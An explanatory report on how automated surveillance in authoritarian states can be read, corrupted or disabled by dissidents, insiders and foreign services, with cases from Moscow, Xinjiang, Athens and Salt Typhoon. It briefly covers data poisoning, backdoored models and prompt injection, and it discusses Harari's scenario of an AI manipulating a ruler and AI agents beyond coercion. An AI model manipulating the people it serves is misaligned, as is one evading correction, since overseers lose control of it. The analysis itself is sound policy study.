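# AI enforcement systems in authoritarian states as targets for dissidents and foreign intelligence services

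## How automated enforcement works and where it can be attacked

For most of the twentieth century, authoritarian governments relied on informers, card files and patrols to find their opponents. Many now also use cameras, internet filters, linked databases and artificial intelligence (AI). An enforcement system consists of the sensors, databases, software, AI models and staff that a state uses to find and punish people. Because much of this system is computing equipment, it has an attack surface, meaning all the points where an outsider or insider could read, alter or disable it.

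Such systems are common. *State Digital Surveillance Risk Landscape*, a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, rates the risk from government digital surveillance as high or very high in 31 countries and places Belarus, China, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia in the top tier. The company writes for organizations with travelling staff, so its ratings reflect danger to foreigners as well as domestic repression.

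### From a protest to an arrest

On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The figure held a banner that stated this and included an obscenity. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights reconstructed what happened next.

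By the next day the metro's anti-extremism police, monitoring the internet, had found pictures of the ride on a public Telegram channel. By 26 August they had Glukhin's name and home address, although nothing in the pictures identified him. On 27 August they watched recordings from metro cameras. On 30 August, by his account, they came to his home at about ten in the morning, missed him, and arrested him at a metro station an hour later. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles (about 283 euros) for failing to give notice of a demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object", meaning the cardboard man.

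The police did not mention facial recognition in their paperwork, which attributed the identification to "operational-search activities". Glukhin said officers told him that the metro's cameras had picked him out. The Court accepted that the police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify him from the Telegram pictures and then to locate him in the metro. It did so because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology, the government did not deny using it, and nobody offered another explanation for so quick an identification. Even in this well-documented case, then, the use of facial recognition is inferred, though the inference is strong. The judgment also reproduces a report by the Russian rights group OVD-Info, which found that other protesters' files did not mention facial recognition either.

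The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression, and awarded him 9,800 euros in damages. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez's *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights* calls it the Court's first judgment on whether facial recognition is compatible with human rights. By then, Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights, and its government had sent the Court nothing since March 2022.

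Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases for its investigation *Facial recognition helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of U.S. tech* (2023) and found that facial recognition cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police also used the system to stop known opponents before they could protest.

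### Sensors, networks and databases

Moscow had about 175,000 surveillance cameras in September 2020 and more than 220,000 in 2022, all with live facial recognition, according to the European Court of Human Rights. Enforcement systems can also use information from sources the state doesn't own. In Glukhin's case, the first useful image came from an online post. In Iran, Recorded Future describes an app called Nazer that vetted volunteers use to report unveiled women, along with the time, place and car number plate. The app then texts a warning to the car's registered owner.

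The networks that carry all this to the servers can also be used to watch people. Deep packet inspection examines internet traffic in transit to filter, throttle or trace it. China's national filter, the Great Firewall, combines it with cruder methods such as blocking addresses. Russia's interception system, SORM, requires phone and internet companies to install devices that connect directly to the security services' control points. The companies' staff cannot see whom the services are monitoring, or whether monitoring is on. An operator at a control point can also delete everything the system holds about a monitored person. An intruder who reached a control point would presumably have the same secrecy.

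A camera image is of little use until someone can match it to a name. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including Sfera, the Moscow metro's facial recognition system. The city introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay fares. It draws on passport files and records from public services and local administration, while Xinjiang's integrated police platform combines many more kinds of records. By 2022, police had used Sfera to find and detain 141 Moscow residents over protests. The reference photographs can come from almost anywhere. The press-freedom group IPI interviewed a journalist named Ivanov, whom police stopped as he entered the metro. His outlet later worked out that Sfera had matched him to a photograph from the outlet's Telegram post about his release from an earlier detention.

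### AI models

Facial recognition software compares faces by converting them into numbers. It finds the face in an image, straightens and crops it, and feeds it to a neural network, a long series of simple calculations with adjustable settings called parameters or weights. The network outputs a template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network so that templates from photographs of the same person are much closer together than templates from photographs of different people. To check a passenger, the system computes a template from the camera image and measures its distance from every template on a watchlist. If the nearest one is within a chosen threshold, the system flags the passenger.

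The number of false positives, innocent people flagged as threats, depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a stranger's face has a one-in-a-million chance of matching any given entry on a watchlist of 10,000 people, and that a million passengers pass the gates each day. Each innocent passenger then has roughly a 1 percent chance of being flagged, and the police receive about 10,000 false positives a day. A stricter threshold reduces that number but increases false negatives, real threats that the system misses. Anyone able to change the threshold could overwhelm the police with false alarms or hide real threats from them without altering the rest of the software.

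The network learns its parameters from examples. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes a training stage from a deployment stage. In the most familiar kind of training, people supply examples labeled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce a measure of error. In deployment, the trained model makes predictions about new images.

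Poorly paid outside workers often prepare those examples. In *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism traced work for NTechLab and Tevian, two suppliers of Moscow's system, to the gig-work platform Toloka. Workers in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh drew boxes around human bodies or labelled what people in short clips were doing. Other tasks involved submitting selfies, and one paid $0.50 for five photographs of the worker's face. The workers learned little about what the tasks were for.

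Each stage has its own weaknesses. Data poisoning means planting false or malicious examples in the data a model learns from or relies on. In evasion, people change their appearance, words or behavior so that the model misjudges them, without altering the model itself. An agency that builds on a model someone else has trained may inherit a backdoor, a hidden way to enter a system or change its behavior.

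That last risk has grown with foundation models, large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and others then adapt to many uses. The best-known kind are the large language models behind chatbots. Some foundation models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Weber (2025) writes in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek can let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, for example, a person in a green hoodie. Unlike a single-purpose face matcher, a language model takes instructions in ordinary words, which also exposes it to what NIST calls indirect prompt injection, in which text planted in material the model processes works as an instruction to it.

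### Chips, suppliers and operators

Comparing one face with a very long list in seconds requires chips that perform many calculations at once. Two of Moscow's suppliers, VisionLabs and NTechLab, used chips from the American company Nvidia for this, as the trade publication Biometric Update noted in *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*. Nvidia and Intel told Reuters that they halted shipments to Russia in March 2022, but customs records Reuters found show imports of Nvidia chips continuing until that October.

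Suppliers are a separate layer because they write the updates and often do the repairs. NTechLab first drew attention in 2016 with FindFace, an app that identified strangers from photographs on a Russian social network. A companion article by the Bureau, *Online gig work is feeding Russia's surveillance machine* (2024), reports that the state defense company Rostec has held a stake in NTechLab since 2018. The investigative outlet VSquare reported that, according to NTechLab's chief executive in October 2023, the company's system was working in 60 Russian regions, up from five in 2021. The company maintains that its customers manage the software independently. Any buyer who relies on foreign equipment has reason to care whether the seller keeps vendor access, the ability to see or change a system after delivery. Many buyers do rely on it. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building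 an international market for digital surveillance* reports that up to 80 percent of the cameras in use in Russia in 2024 came from China under Russian brands.

The operators are the last link in the chain. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and all but one said they understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them. They said police reached them within seconds or minutes of the flag, according to the fuller text that Dunya News carried as *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*. One detainee saw about ten photographs of himself on an officer's handheld device, apparently all from metro cameras. The officers who stopped Ivanov, by contrast, acted on a flag without knowing why they were detaining him.

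### Reading, corrupting and disabling

An intruder can read, corrupt or disable any of these layers. Security engineers call these breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and NIST classifies attacks on AI models in nearly the same way. The consequences for a regime depend on which layer is attacked.

| Layer | If an intruder reads it | If an intruder corrupts it | If an intruder disables it |
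|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The intruder can follow people in the street, officials and police included | Old or false pictures reach the control room | Places go unwatched until repair crews arrive |
| Networks | The intruder learns whom the security services are tracking | Filters pass forbidden sites or block permitted ones | Censorship stops, or the whole country goes offline |
| Databases | The names of suspects, informers and officers come out | Wanted people vanish from the watchlist, or loyal officials appear on it | Cameras still record, but police cannot name the faces |
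| AI models | Opponents learn what the model flags and what it misses | Chosen people pass unflagged, or false alerts flood the police | Officers go back to searching footage by hand |
| Chips | Data leak out during processing | Calculations go wrong in ways that are hard to trace | Matching slows or stops until new chips arrive |
| Suppliers | Designs, customer lists and remote log-ins leak | One tampered update reaches many customers | Updates and spare parts stop |
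| Operators | Orders and routines become known | Officers act on false orders or file false reports | Flags arrive and nobody responds |

Staff will notice a dead camera quickly, but they may take months to notice forty altered entries in a watchlist, and the police will keep making arrests from it in the meantime. An intruder who only reads the data can go unnoticed even longer, because the system can keep behaving as it did before.

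### What is in use and what is projected

Face matching is routine. Turkish authorities used it to identify and detain people after the mass protests of March 2025, according to Recorded Future. Global Voices reports that Russian police used surveillance footage to identify a pensioner from Astrakhan who had written "No to War" on buildings, and a court gave him three years of restricted freedom for it. Traffic filtering is just as established and is sold commercially. Between 2019 and 2025, the Chinese company Geedge Networks exported tools similar to the Great Firewall to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar.

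AI also helps censor content and sort alerts. Chinese developers build the party's restrictions into their language models, which will not answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests. In Chinese police command centers, Weber writes, software sifts and displays incoming data, and AI can suggest where to send patrols and how many officers an incident needs. Sania and colleagues found that in Xinjiang, advanced cameras gather the data, but simple, fixed rules determine who is detained, rather than machine-learning predictions.

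Automated systems can already refuse someone a train ticket, but people still have to make arrests. Weber expects robots to arrest dissidents eventually, and he imagines a self-driving car that locks its doors and delivers its owner to a police station. For now, he reports, Chinese police robots may identify suspicious behavior but may not arrest anyone, and the police follow the maxim "digital assistants, not digital deciders". The nearest thing to an exception is a city-management system that the computer maker Lenovo introduced in March 2025, with Wuyishan and Yichang as the first two cities. It can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, though people still set its goals and approve crucial decisions.

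### Who attacks, and why

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026* names foreign states, cybercriminals and politically motivated hackers among the threats to Canada. An authoritarian government faces the same kinds of threats, along with threats from its own citizens and employees.

Dissidents mostly want to stay unidentified, warn one another and publish proof of what the state does. They have little money and a lot to lose, so more of them can evade the systems than hack them. Insiders such as police officers, technicians and contractors already have valid passwords. They may act from conscience, resentment or greed, or to protect themselves in case the government falls.

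Foreign intelligence services have the most patience and the largest budgets. They usually want to read a system's data for years without being discovered, though some also want to be able to corrupt or disable the system at a chosen time, such as the start of a war. Criminals want data they can sell or a victim who will pay, and they care little about the victim's politics.

These aims can conflict. A foreign service that watches a capital through the regime's own cameras has a reason to keep them running, while dissidents caught on the same footage would like them off. But all of these attackers target the same equipment, and authoritarian governments are relying on it for more of their coercion. Does that make these governments easier or harder to subvert, from inside and outside?

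## The case that automation makes regimes harder to subvert

Repression has usually required many people. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright report in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* that by 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had almost 100,000 regular employees and, by some accounts, between 500,000 and two million informants in a country of about 16 million. Any of them could have leaked what they knew, and the regime relied on nearly all of them to keep obeying. The argument that automation protects dictators starts from that dependence, because a ruler who needs fewer people has fewer who might leak or disobey.

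### Fewer human hands

*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) describes revolution from below and a palace coup as two threats to an authoritarian government. The government's own employees can contribute to either by leaking secrets, refusing orders, or changing sides and taking their weapons and passwords with them. One person can leak a secret, but refusal usually has to involve many people to be effective, because a commander can quickly replace one soldier who won't fire but not a whole regiment.

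Software has replaced human work most clearly in censorship. Chinese internet companies are liable for what their users post, so they employed thousands of people to read whatever the automatic filters found suspicious. The filters were easy to fool. To mention censorship, ironically called "harmonization", some users wrote "river crab", which sounds the same in Chinese. Others posted their text as an upside-down image. *AI in an iron grip* (2026), an article in the independent Russian outlet The Insider, reports that newer models catch such tricks and that companies now need people mainly to train the models and decide the hardest political cases. Karpa and his co-authors made a more cautious claim in 2021, that algorithms assisted human censors and sometimes replaced them. As censors are replaced, fewer people know what the state wants hidden.

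The employees who remain do more of their work on computers, which can record every search, opened file and dismissed alert. A Stasi officer could warn a neighbor without leaving a trace, but a police officer who looks up an activist's file before warning her leaves a log entry. Such logs protect a ruler only if the employees can't erase them, so someone else has to keep them.

Automation can also make the orders that people still carry out easier to obey. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, note that visible violence risks a public backlash and can weaken a government's control over the forces that carry it out. Arresting one organizer at home is a much easier order for police to obey than firing on a crowd. If the arrest prevents the crowd from forming, the police's willingness to fire is never tested.

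### Doing without cooperation

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar take this reasoning to its conclusion in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). People trying to seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and the risk of refusal limited what they could do. If AI systems become able to plan operations, run an administration, hack opponents and control weapons as well as people can, a small group could seize power without that cooperation. A leader could have such systems built to obey him personally, or keep the most capable ones for himself.

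Davidson and his co-authors write mainly about seizures of power, including in democracies. But their reasoning applies at least as well to a dictator already in office, who can replace soldiers and officials openly.

Rulers would benefit from automation well before machines replaced every officer. In an invented example, a crackdown needs 10,000 police officers and the regime has 12,000, but a third would refuse. That leaves 8,000, so the crackdown fails. If software and cameras reduce the number needed to 2,000, the regime can carry out the same crackdown with the most loyal quarter of the willing officers. A partly automated force could therefore be much more dependable than the one it replaced, even if no officer had become more loyal.

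A commenter on the version of the report posted to LessWrong, an online forum, argues that anyone who seizes power through AI has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to keep it in check. The same would be true of a dictator who replaced his army with AI. He would depend on the systems and on whoever built and maintains them, instead of on his soldiers. The argument that he is harder to subvert assumes that the systems obey only him.

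The argument that automation makes regimes harder to subvert is also a forecast. In 2025 China was the most advanced surveillance state, but its police robots were still not allowed to arrest anyone, according to Weber.

### Finding plots and outspending opponents

Conspirators have to communicate and usually have to meet, and both leave data. According to The Insider, Chinese systems alert the police when several people already on file start following matching routes, and cameras can flag someone unfolding a banner before the writing is visible. The same tools would work on military officers plotting a coup. A government can also use surveillance to check on its own officials. Frantz and colleagues cite research finding that the Chinese authorities often leave posts about local corruption online because the posts show how local officials are performing.

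A central government that censors heavily can come to depend on regional officials or the security services for information, and Karpa and colleagues point out that they can exploit this for their own ends. A direct feed of data from an automated system lets the ruler check their reports, provided the same security service doesn't also run the feed. There is better evidence that automation helps regimes against protesters and local officials than against palace plots, which governments have good reason to keep quiet about when they discover them.

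A state also has more money than its dissidents, who mostly work unpaid and in hiding. It can pay engineers to watch its networks around the clock, replace whatever an attacker breaks and arrest any attacker who lives within its borders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Dictators' Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices* cites the political scientists Nils Weidmann and Espen Rød, who call government control over the internet "highly asymmetrical" in relation to activists. It adds that protest movements with a strong online presence nevertheless won in Armenia, Sudan and The Gambia. The state has this advantage only over dissidents. A large foreign intelligence service may have better engineers than the regime, and the regime's police can't arrest them.

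### Do digitally repressive dictatorships last longer?

Between 1946 and 2000 the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years, and since 2000 for nearly 25. Democracy Digest cites these figures, from Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, as a sign that digital tools have made dictatorships more durable. On their own, the figures are weak evidence about technology, because the post-2000 group includes the regimes of North Korea (dating from 1948), China (1949) and Cuba (1959), which had all lasted for decades before they had significant digital tools.

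The statistical tests by Frantz and colleagues are more informative. The researchers built an index from country experts' ratings of how far each government censored, monitored or shut down social media, filtered or shut down the internet, and set up social media platforms under its own control. They compared protests and regime collapses from 2001 to 2017 with the previous year's index, because an uprising could have affected the ratings for the year in which it happened. In Tunisia, for example, the experts' scores fell sharply in the year the dictator was overthrown.

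The result for protest is fairly strong. When a dictatorship's score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the probability of any anti-government protest in a given year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58 percent. The number of protests also fell. Because the test follows the same regimes over time, lasting differences between countries can't explain the result. Other factors that changed along with the repression could still explain it, though the test controls for several such factors, including population and the leader's years in power.

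The results on regime survival are mixed. Regimes that scored one unit higher on digital repression had an annual risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, a reduction of about a third from the 3.7 percent baseline. But when a regime increased its digital repression, the effect on its own risk was close to zero and statistically insignificant. The difference between regimes also lost its significance under two other common estimation methods.

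Dictatorships that repress more online tend to last longer, but the repression may not be the reason. Regimes that are already secure may have more time and better organization to build digital repression systems. The sample has only 41 collapses, so a modest effect would be hard to detect, and the near-zero result does not prove that digital repression is useless to a ruler. Frantz and colleagues make no causal claim about survival. Their index also leaves out facial recognition, so it is at best indirect evidence about AI.

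### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition directly. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news coverage. They searched almost three million government contracts and found about 28,000 in which police and other security bodies bought from facial recognition companies. They compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

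Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest preceded an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in security purchases the next quarter. A third factor, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both. To rule this out, the study looked at unrest that depended on the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can keep people in a particular city from joining them, but it has no obvious influence on that city's plans to buy software. Such unrest also led to purchases, and the estimated effect was larger.

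It was harder to establish whether the purchases worked. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused unrest. The paper therefore tested whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets had less effect in prefectures that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. A stock one standard deviation larger reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a larger joint stock of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras reduced it by more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce it. AI bought by banks, hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services did not significantly reduce it either, which makes it less likely that well-run, technology-minded prefectures are just calmer places.

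This is the best evidence in the literature discussed here that AI itself suppresses unrest. But the purchases of facial recognition, unlike the weather, are not close to random. A prefecture that bought more may have changed in other ways at the same time, for example by recruiting informants. The researchers tested two such explanations, police hiring and the career ambitions of local leaders, and neither accounted for the result. In the simplest version of the test, the reduction of a quarter is significant only at the 10 percent level, though it is significant at the 5 percent level when they allow for differences in population. The study also measures only local unrest, most of which never threatens the Communist Party. Beraja and colleagues decline to conclude that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

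The study also provides one of the few direct measurements of the claim that automation lets regimes rely on fewer people. A year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is consistent with the claim, although the finding covers recruitment and not the total size of the force. Desk officers who work with the system's output probably see more of its data than patrol officers do, so the shift may also move the force toward positions where leaks do more damage to the regime.

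Government spending on repression also funded better tools. Within two years of receiving its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly 50 percent. Such companies became more likely to export.

### From surveillance to automated force

In two studies of digital repression, people still made the arrests. Frantz and colleagues found that when dictatorships increased digital repression, state torture and political killings also increased. In Egypt, one of their examples, the government installed spyware on dissidents' phones and arrested at least 33 opposition figures with its help. In her book *Repression in the Digital Age*, Anita Gohdes reaches a similar conclusion from the war in Syria and from Iran. The Social Science Research Council summarizes her conclusion as being that digital infrastructure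 supports security forces in their use of violence.

These findings fit the claim that surveillance helps rulers find opponents early and keep protests small, but they do not support the further claim that rulers will need fewer enforcers. In the short run they may count against it, because a government that arrests and tortures more people needs jailers and interrogators.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar predict that automated force would benefit a regime when its police stop obeying orders. The Chinese data can't be used to estimate the size of that benefit, because police in China kept obeying throughout. The case for automated force therefore rests on reasoning about what machines could do, with the surveillance studies supporting its earlier steps.

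Most dictatorships are also far behind China's level of automation. The Insider reports that in May 2026 only about 7 percent of Russia's 15 million cameras were connected to AI, although Moscow has a dense network.

### Fewer people with more access

Critics object that a smaller staff leaves fewer people to compromise but makes each of them more valuable. A database administrator might be able to copy the entire database, whereas a Stasi informant could betray only a handler and a few neighbors.

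Simple arithmetic shows that the objection is serious. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each employee has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning against the regime in a given year, and that each can expose an equal share of its secrets. A staff of 100,000 produces about 100 traitors a year, who together expose 0.1 percent of the secrets. A staff of 200 produces about one traitor every five years, who exposes 0.5 percent. The average annual loss is the same, so cutting the staff does not help the ruler unless he also makes each remaining person less likely to turn or limits what one person can do alone.

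Defenders of the view can reply that 200 people are much easier to vet and monitor than 100,000. A government can pay 200 people very well, investigate their families and finances, and review their logs every day. It can also require two of them to approve any change to a watchlist or any large export of data. If each member of a pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of betraying the government in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that both do so that year is one in a million. The real figure would be higher, because colleagues can share a grievance or take money from the same foreign service, but it could still be far lower than the chance for one person acting alone.

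A regime can also block outsiders by keeping its most sensitive systems off the internet. The Insider reports that authoritarian governments run the AI models behind city-wide video surveillance and biometric control on isolated networks, which prevents remote control from the United States. An attacker abroad would then need help from someone with inside access, and the regime watches those people most closely.

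Isolating a system from outside networks can make it harder to build, though. Russia's security service, the FSB, commissioned a system called Pauk ("spider") to pick out activists from news coverage and forecast protests. It was meant to gather articles on an outside network and combine them with the FSB's files on a closed one. The contractor, a company in Kazan, never built a stable service that met the requirements for working across the two networks, and the project failed.

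## The case that automation gives a regime's enemies more to attack

People who think automation makes a regime more vulnerable accept that software can do the work of many police officers and censors, but they argue that it works just as well for anyone else who gains control of it. A foreign intelligence service that gets into a capital's camera network, as happened in Tehran, can use it to follow ministers and generals.

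A ruler's own officials may also take control of an enforcement system. During the covid pandemic, Chinese phone apps gave each citizen a colored health code to help contain the virus, and a red code could confine people to their homes. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly tried to protect themselves from a banking scandal by turning depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*).

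Automation also gathers into a few places what thousands of people used to hold separately, as happened with American wiretapping. Police once tapped a phone by attaching clips to a line at the local exchange. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which required phone companies to build wiretapping into their digital switches, the computers that connect calls. The cybersecurity professor Susan Landau (2024) writes in *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* that companies came to store wiretap orders more centrally and that automation largely removed people from the process. She considers it easier to hack a system than to find and turn a phone company employee. The computer scientist Matt Blaze made the same point to a congressional committee in April 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025).

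An employee who receives a suspicious order to tap the prime minister's phone may hesitate, ask to see the warrant or tell a colleague. Software carries out any command in the right form, and an intruder who has corrupted one machine can often copy the change to every machine of the same model. A ruler who can't inspect the software can't tell whether he is still the only one controlling it.

### Vodafone Greece, 2004–05

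In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, unknown intruders installed software on switches at the mobile phone company Vodafone Greece. It copied the calls of about 100 phones to other mobile phones, where the intruders could listen and probably record. The targets included Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis and his wife, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior military officers, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the case from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

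The intruders used a wiretapping system that was already in Vodafone's switches. Ericsson, the Swedish company that made the switches, had delivered it with a software upgrade in early 2003. In Ericsson's design, one program copies the calls, while a second lets phone company staff enter court orders and keeps a list of them. An auditor can find unauthorized taps by comparing that list with the taps that are running. But Vodafone had not bought the second program, so it had no list of orders to check the taps against.

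The rogue software also altered the tools that technicians would have used to find it. Vodafone relied on the switches' own output to check them, and the software hid the tapping programs from the list of running programs. Technicians normally verify the existing code before an upgrade, and Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the software falsified those checks too.

The tapping lasted about seven months. (Landau gives ten, but the dated timeline in *The Athens Affair* runs from August 2004 to March 2005.) It was discovered because an update the intruders made to their software on 24 January 2005 accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving, which triggered an automatic failure report. Ericsson investigated and told Vodafone on 4 March that it had found unauthorized software. Four days later Vodafone's chief executive ordered technicians to remove it, which probably warned the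 intruders before the police could locate their phones. When Prevelakis and Spinellis published *The Athens Affair* in July 2007, nobody had identified the culprits.

The Vodafone case is good evidence that an owner can lose control of a surveillance function without noticing, but weaker evidence that hacking a machine is easier than recruiting a person. Few people could write such software, although a company in Athens had done much of Ericsson's programming for the switches for 15 years. Help from someone inside Vodafone would have made the early stages much easier, but investigators found no conclusive proof that anyone there had helped.

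### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese state, had broken into several American broadband carriers and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The next month, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) jointly confirmed that hackers had stolen customers' call records and copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The hackers had also compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics.

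The victims included senior members of both the Trump and Harris presidential campaigns, according to JED's *FTCN Replay Cybersecurity Expert Warns of Government Vulnerabilities Following Salt Typhoon Attack* (2025). Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser to President Biden, said the group had recorded phone calls of "very senior" political figures, as ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* notes. It is unclear how long the hackers could listen, but the *Journal*'s sources said they might have had access to the wiretap infrastructure "for months or longer".

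The function the hackers used is also less certain than in Athens. Landau writes that the breach "almost certainly" resulted from CALEA, but she adds that nobody had released technical details. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says the hackers took the route built for police access, but it too relies on press reports. The official statement establishes that the hackers copied court-order data, but not that they got in through the wiretapping systems or used those systems to record the politicians' calls.

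The court-order data may have been more useful to China than the calls. A foreign service can use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its agents the FBI has discovered and, by omission, which are still safe. If the hackers obtained the list, Landau writes, the failure was roughly as bad as putting Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow, in charge of Russian counterintelligence at the FBI. A dictator's watchlist would be just as useful to officers planning a coup, who could learn which of them the secret police already suspected.

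### Rulers who act on a machine's advice

In both wiretapping cases, the machines copied information and people decided what to do with it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Nexus*, a 2024 book on information networks, is more worried about AI that advises a ruler or decides for him. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argues that autocrats have usually had most to fear from subordinates, who could overthrow them or turn them into puppets, and that an autocrat who gives AI too much power could become its puppet.

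Harari thinks democracies are much less exposed to this. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still meet opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. In a highly centralized state it would have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

In Harari's argument the manipulator is the AI itself, but the reasoning also applies to a person who has corrupted an AI. Suppose a security service uses software to rank generals by their risk of disloyalty. An enemy who could raise the score of the ablest loyal general might get the ruler to arrest him, without recruiting any conspirators. This works only if the ruler trusts the score more than the people who dispute it. A suspicious ruler might, because he would also suspect anyone who defended the general. But he might equally distrust the software and ask a rival agency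 to check the score.

Harari also thinks AI could help dictators in some ways. He says it could track citizens far more easily than Romania's communist-era secret police did, and it might let a central government process the kind of information that overwhelmed Soviet officials. These claims are compatible with his warning, because a ruler can gain control over his citizens while becoming easier to deceive.

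The legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) makes a broader version of the argument in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, predicting that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. He gives several reasons. Hackers and AI agents (programs that can pursue tasks on their own) can cross borders that the police can't. Dictatorships control people through threats, but a government can't imprison an AI agent or frighten it into confessing. Dictatorships also depend on loyalty to a party or nation, which Veitch thinks an AI can only simulate. Finally, governments that justify their rule by economic growth may face many angry citizens if AI makes their labor redundant.

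The point about hacking applies to systems already in use, but the points about punishment and loyalty apply to autonomous agents. Most enforcement systems today are face matchers, filters and databases. A government could also shut down or retrain a disobedient agent and punish the engineers responsible, if it noticed the disobedience in time. Veitch argues that democracies can't control autonomous AI either, so his article gives dictators reasons to worry but doesn't show that they have more to fear than elected governments do.

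### Why democracies survive the same weaknesses

Neither wiretapping case brought down a government, though both happened in democracies that had not been especially careful about security. Civil liberties groups objected in 1997 to putting CALEA into effect before the industry had settled its security procedures. When Landau met officials of the Federal Communications Commission, which enforces CALEA, in 2011, she found that they had never considered requiring security tests of the switches. A former technical director at the National Security Agency told her later that year that the agency had found security problems in every switch it tested. The United States neglected such faults for decades and survived the consequences, so perhaps a dictatorship can too.

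One answer is that an elected government doesn't depend on its wiretaps to stay in office. Losing them harms criminal investigations and counterintelligence, but a ruler who relies on surveillance to prevent uprisings and coups could lose power without it.

Critics of automated repression also reply that dictatorships are slower to find and repair faults. A technician who discovers an intruder in the police database has to report that his superiors failed to protect it. If they can punish him for saying so, and no newspaper or court will take up his case, he has good reason to keep quiet. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe similar incentives in China, where local officials may suppress alerts or underreport incidents to look competent, and vendors may overstate their products' reliability. Their account concerns bad data on political threats, so it supports the claim about security faults only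 indirectly.

The American record partly supports the reply. Bloomberg Law's *US Investigating Breach of Telecoms by China-Linked Hackers* says the FBI and CISA publicly confirmed that they were investigating the telecom intrusions after the *New York Times* reported that the hackers had targeted data from a former president's phones. In December 2024, three weeks after the November statement, CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand published advice on securing networks against such attacks.

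The FBI was also fairly quick to disclose that intruders had reached a system holding records of monitored calls and internet activity, along with personal data on people under investigation. *FBI Warns Congress* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the bureau noticed unusual activity on 17 February 2026 and told Congress 15 days later. By early April, the bureau had still not said publicly how long the intruders might have been inside.

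Other evidence weakens the reply. A 2022 report warned the US government that weaknesses in the phone networks had created a "perilous" situation (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). CISA kept the report from the public for years. Senator Ron Wyden, who read it in 2023, accused the agency of a cover-up and argued that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards (National Law Review, *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) Agrees to Release Report*). Repairs were also slow, and a congressional investigation found in 2026 that three Chinese state-owned companies still had equipment, data center space or network connections in the United States despite earlier crackdowns (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*).

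In Greece, Vodafone took the matter to the prime minister's office instead of the independent communications privacy authority. The government gave the public no details until February 2006, almost eleven months after technicians had removed the software. Vodafone lost or destroyed access logs and visitor books during the investigations. The privacy authority later fined the company 76 million euros. Prevelakis and Spinellis warn that looking for someone to punish encourages phone companies to hide such incidents, so democracies can also punish companies for reporting bad news.

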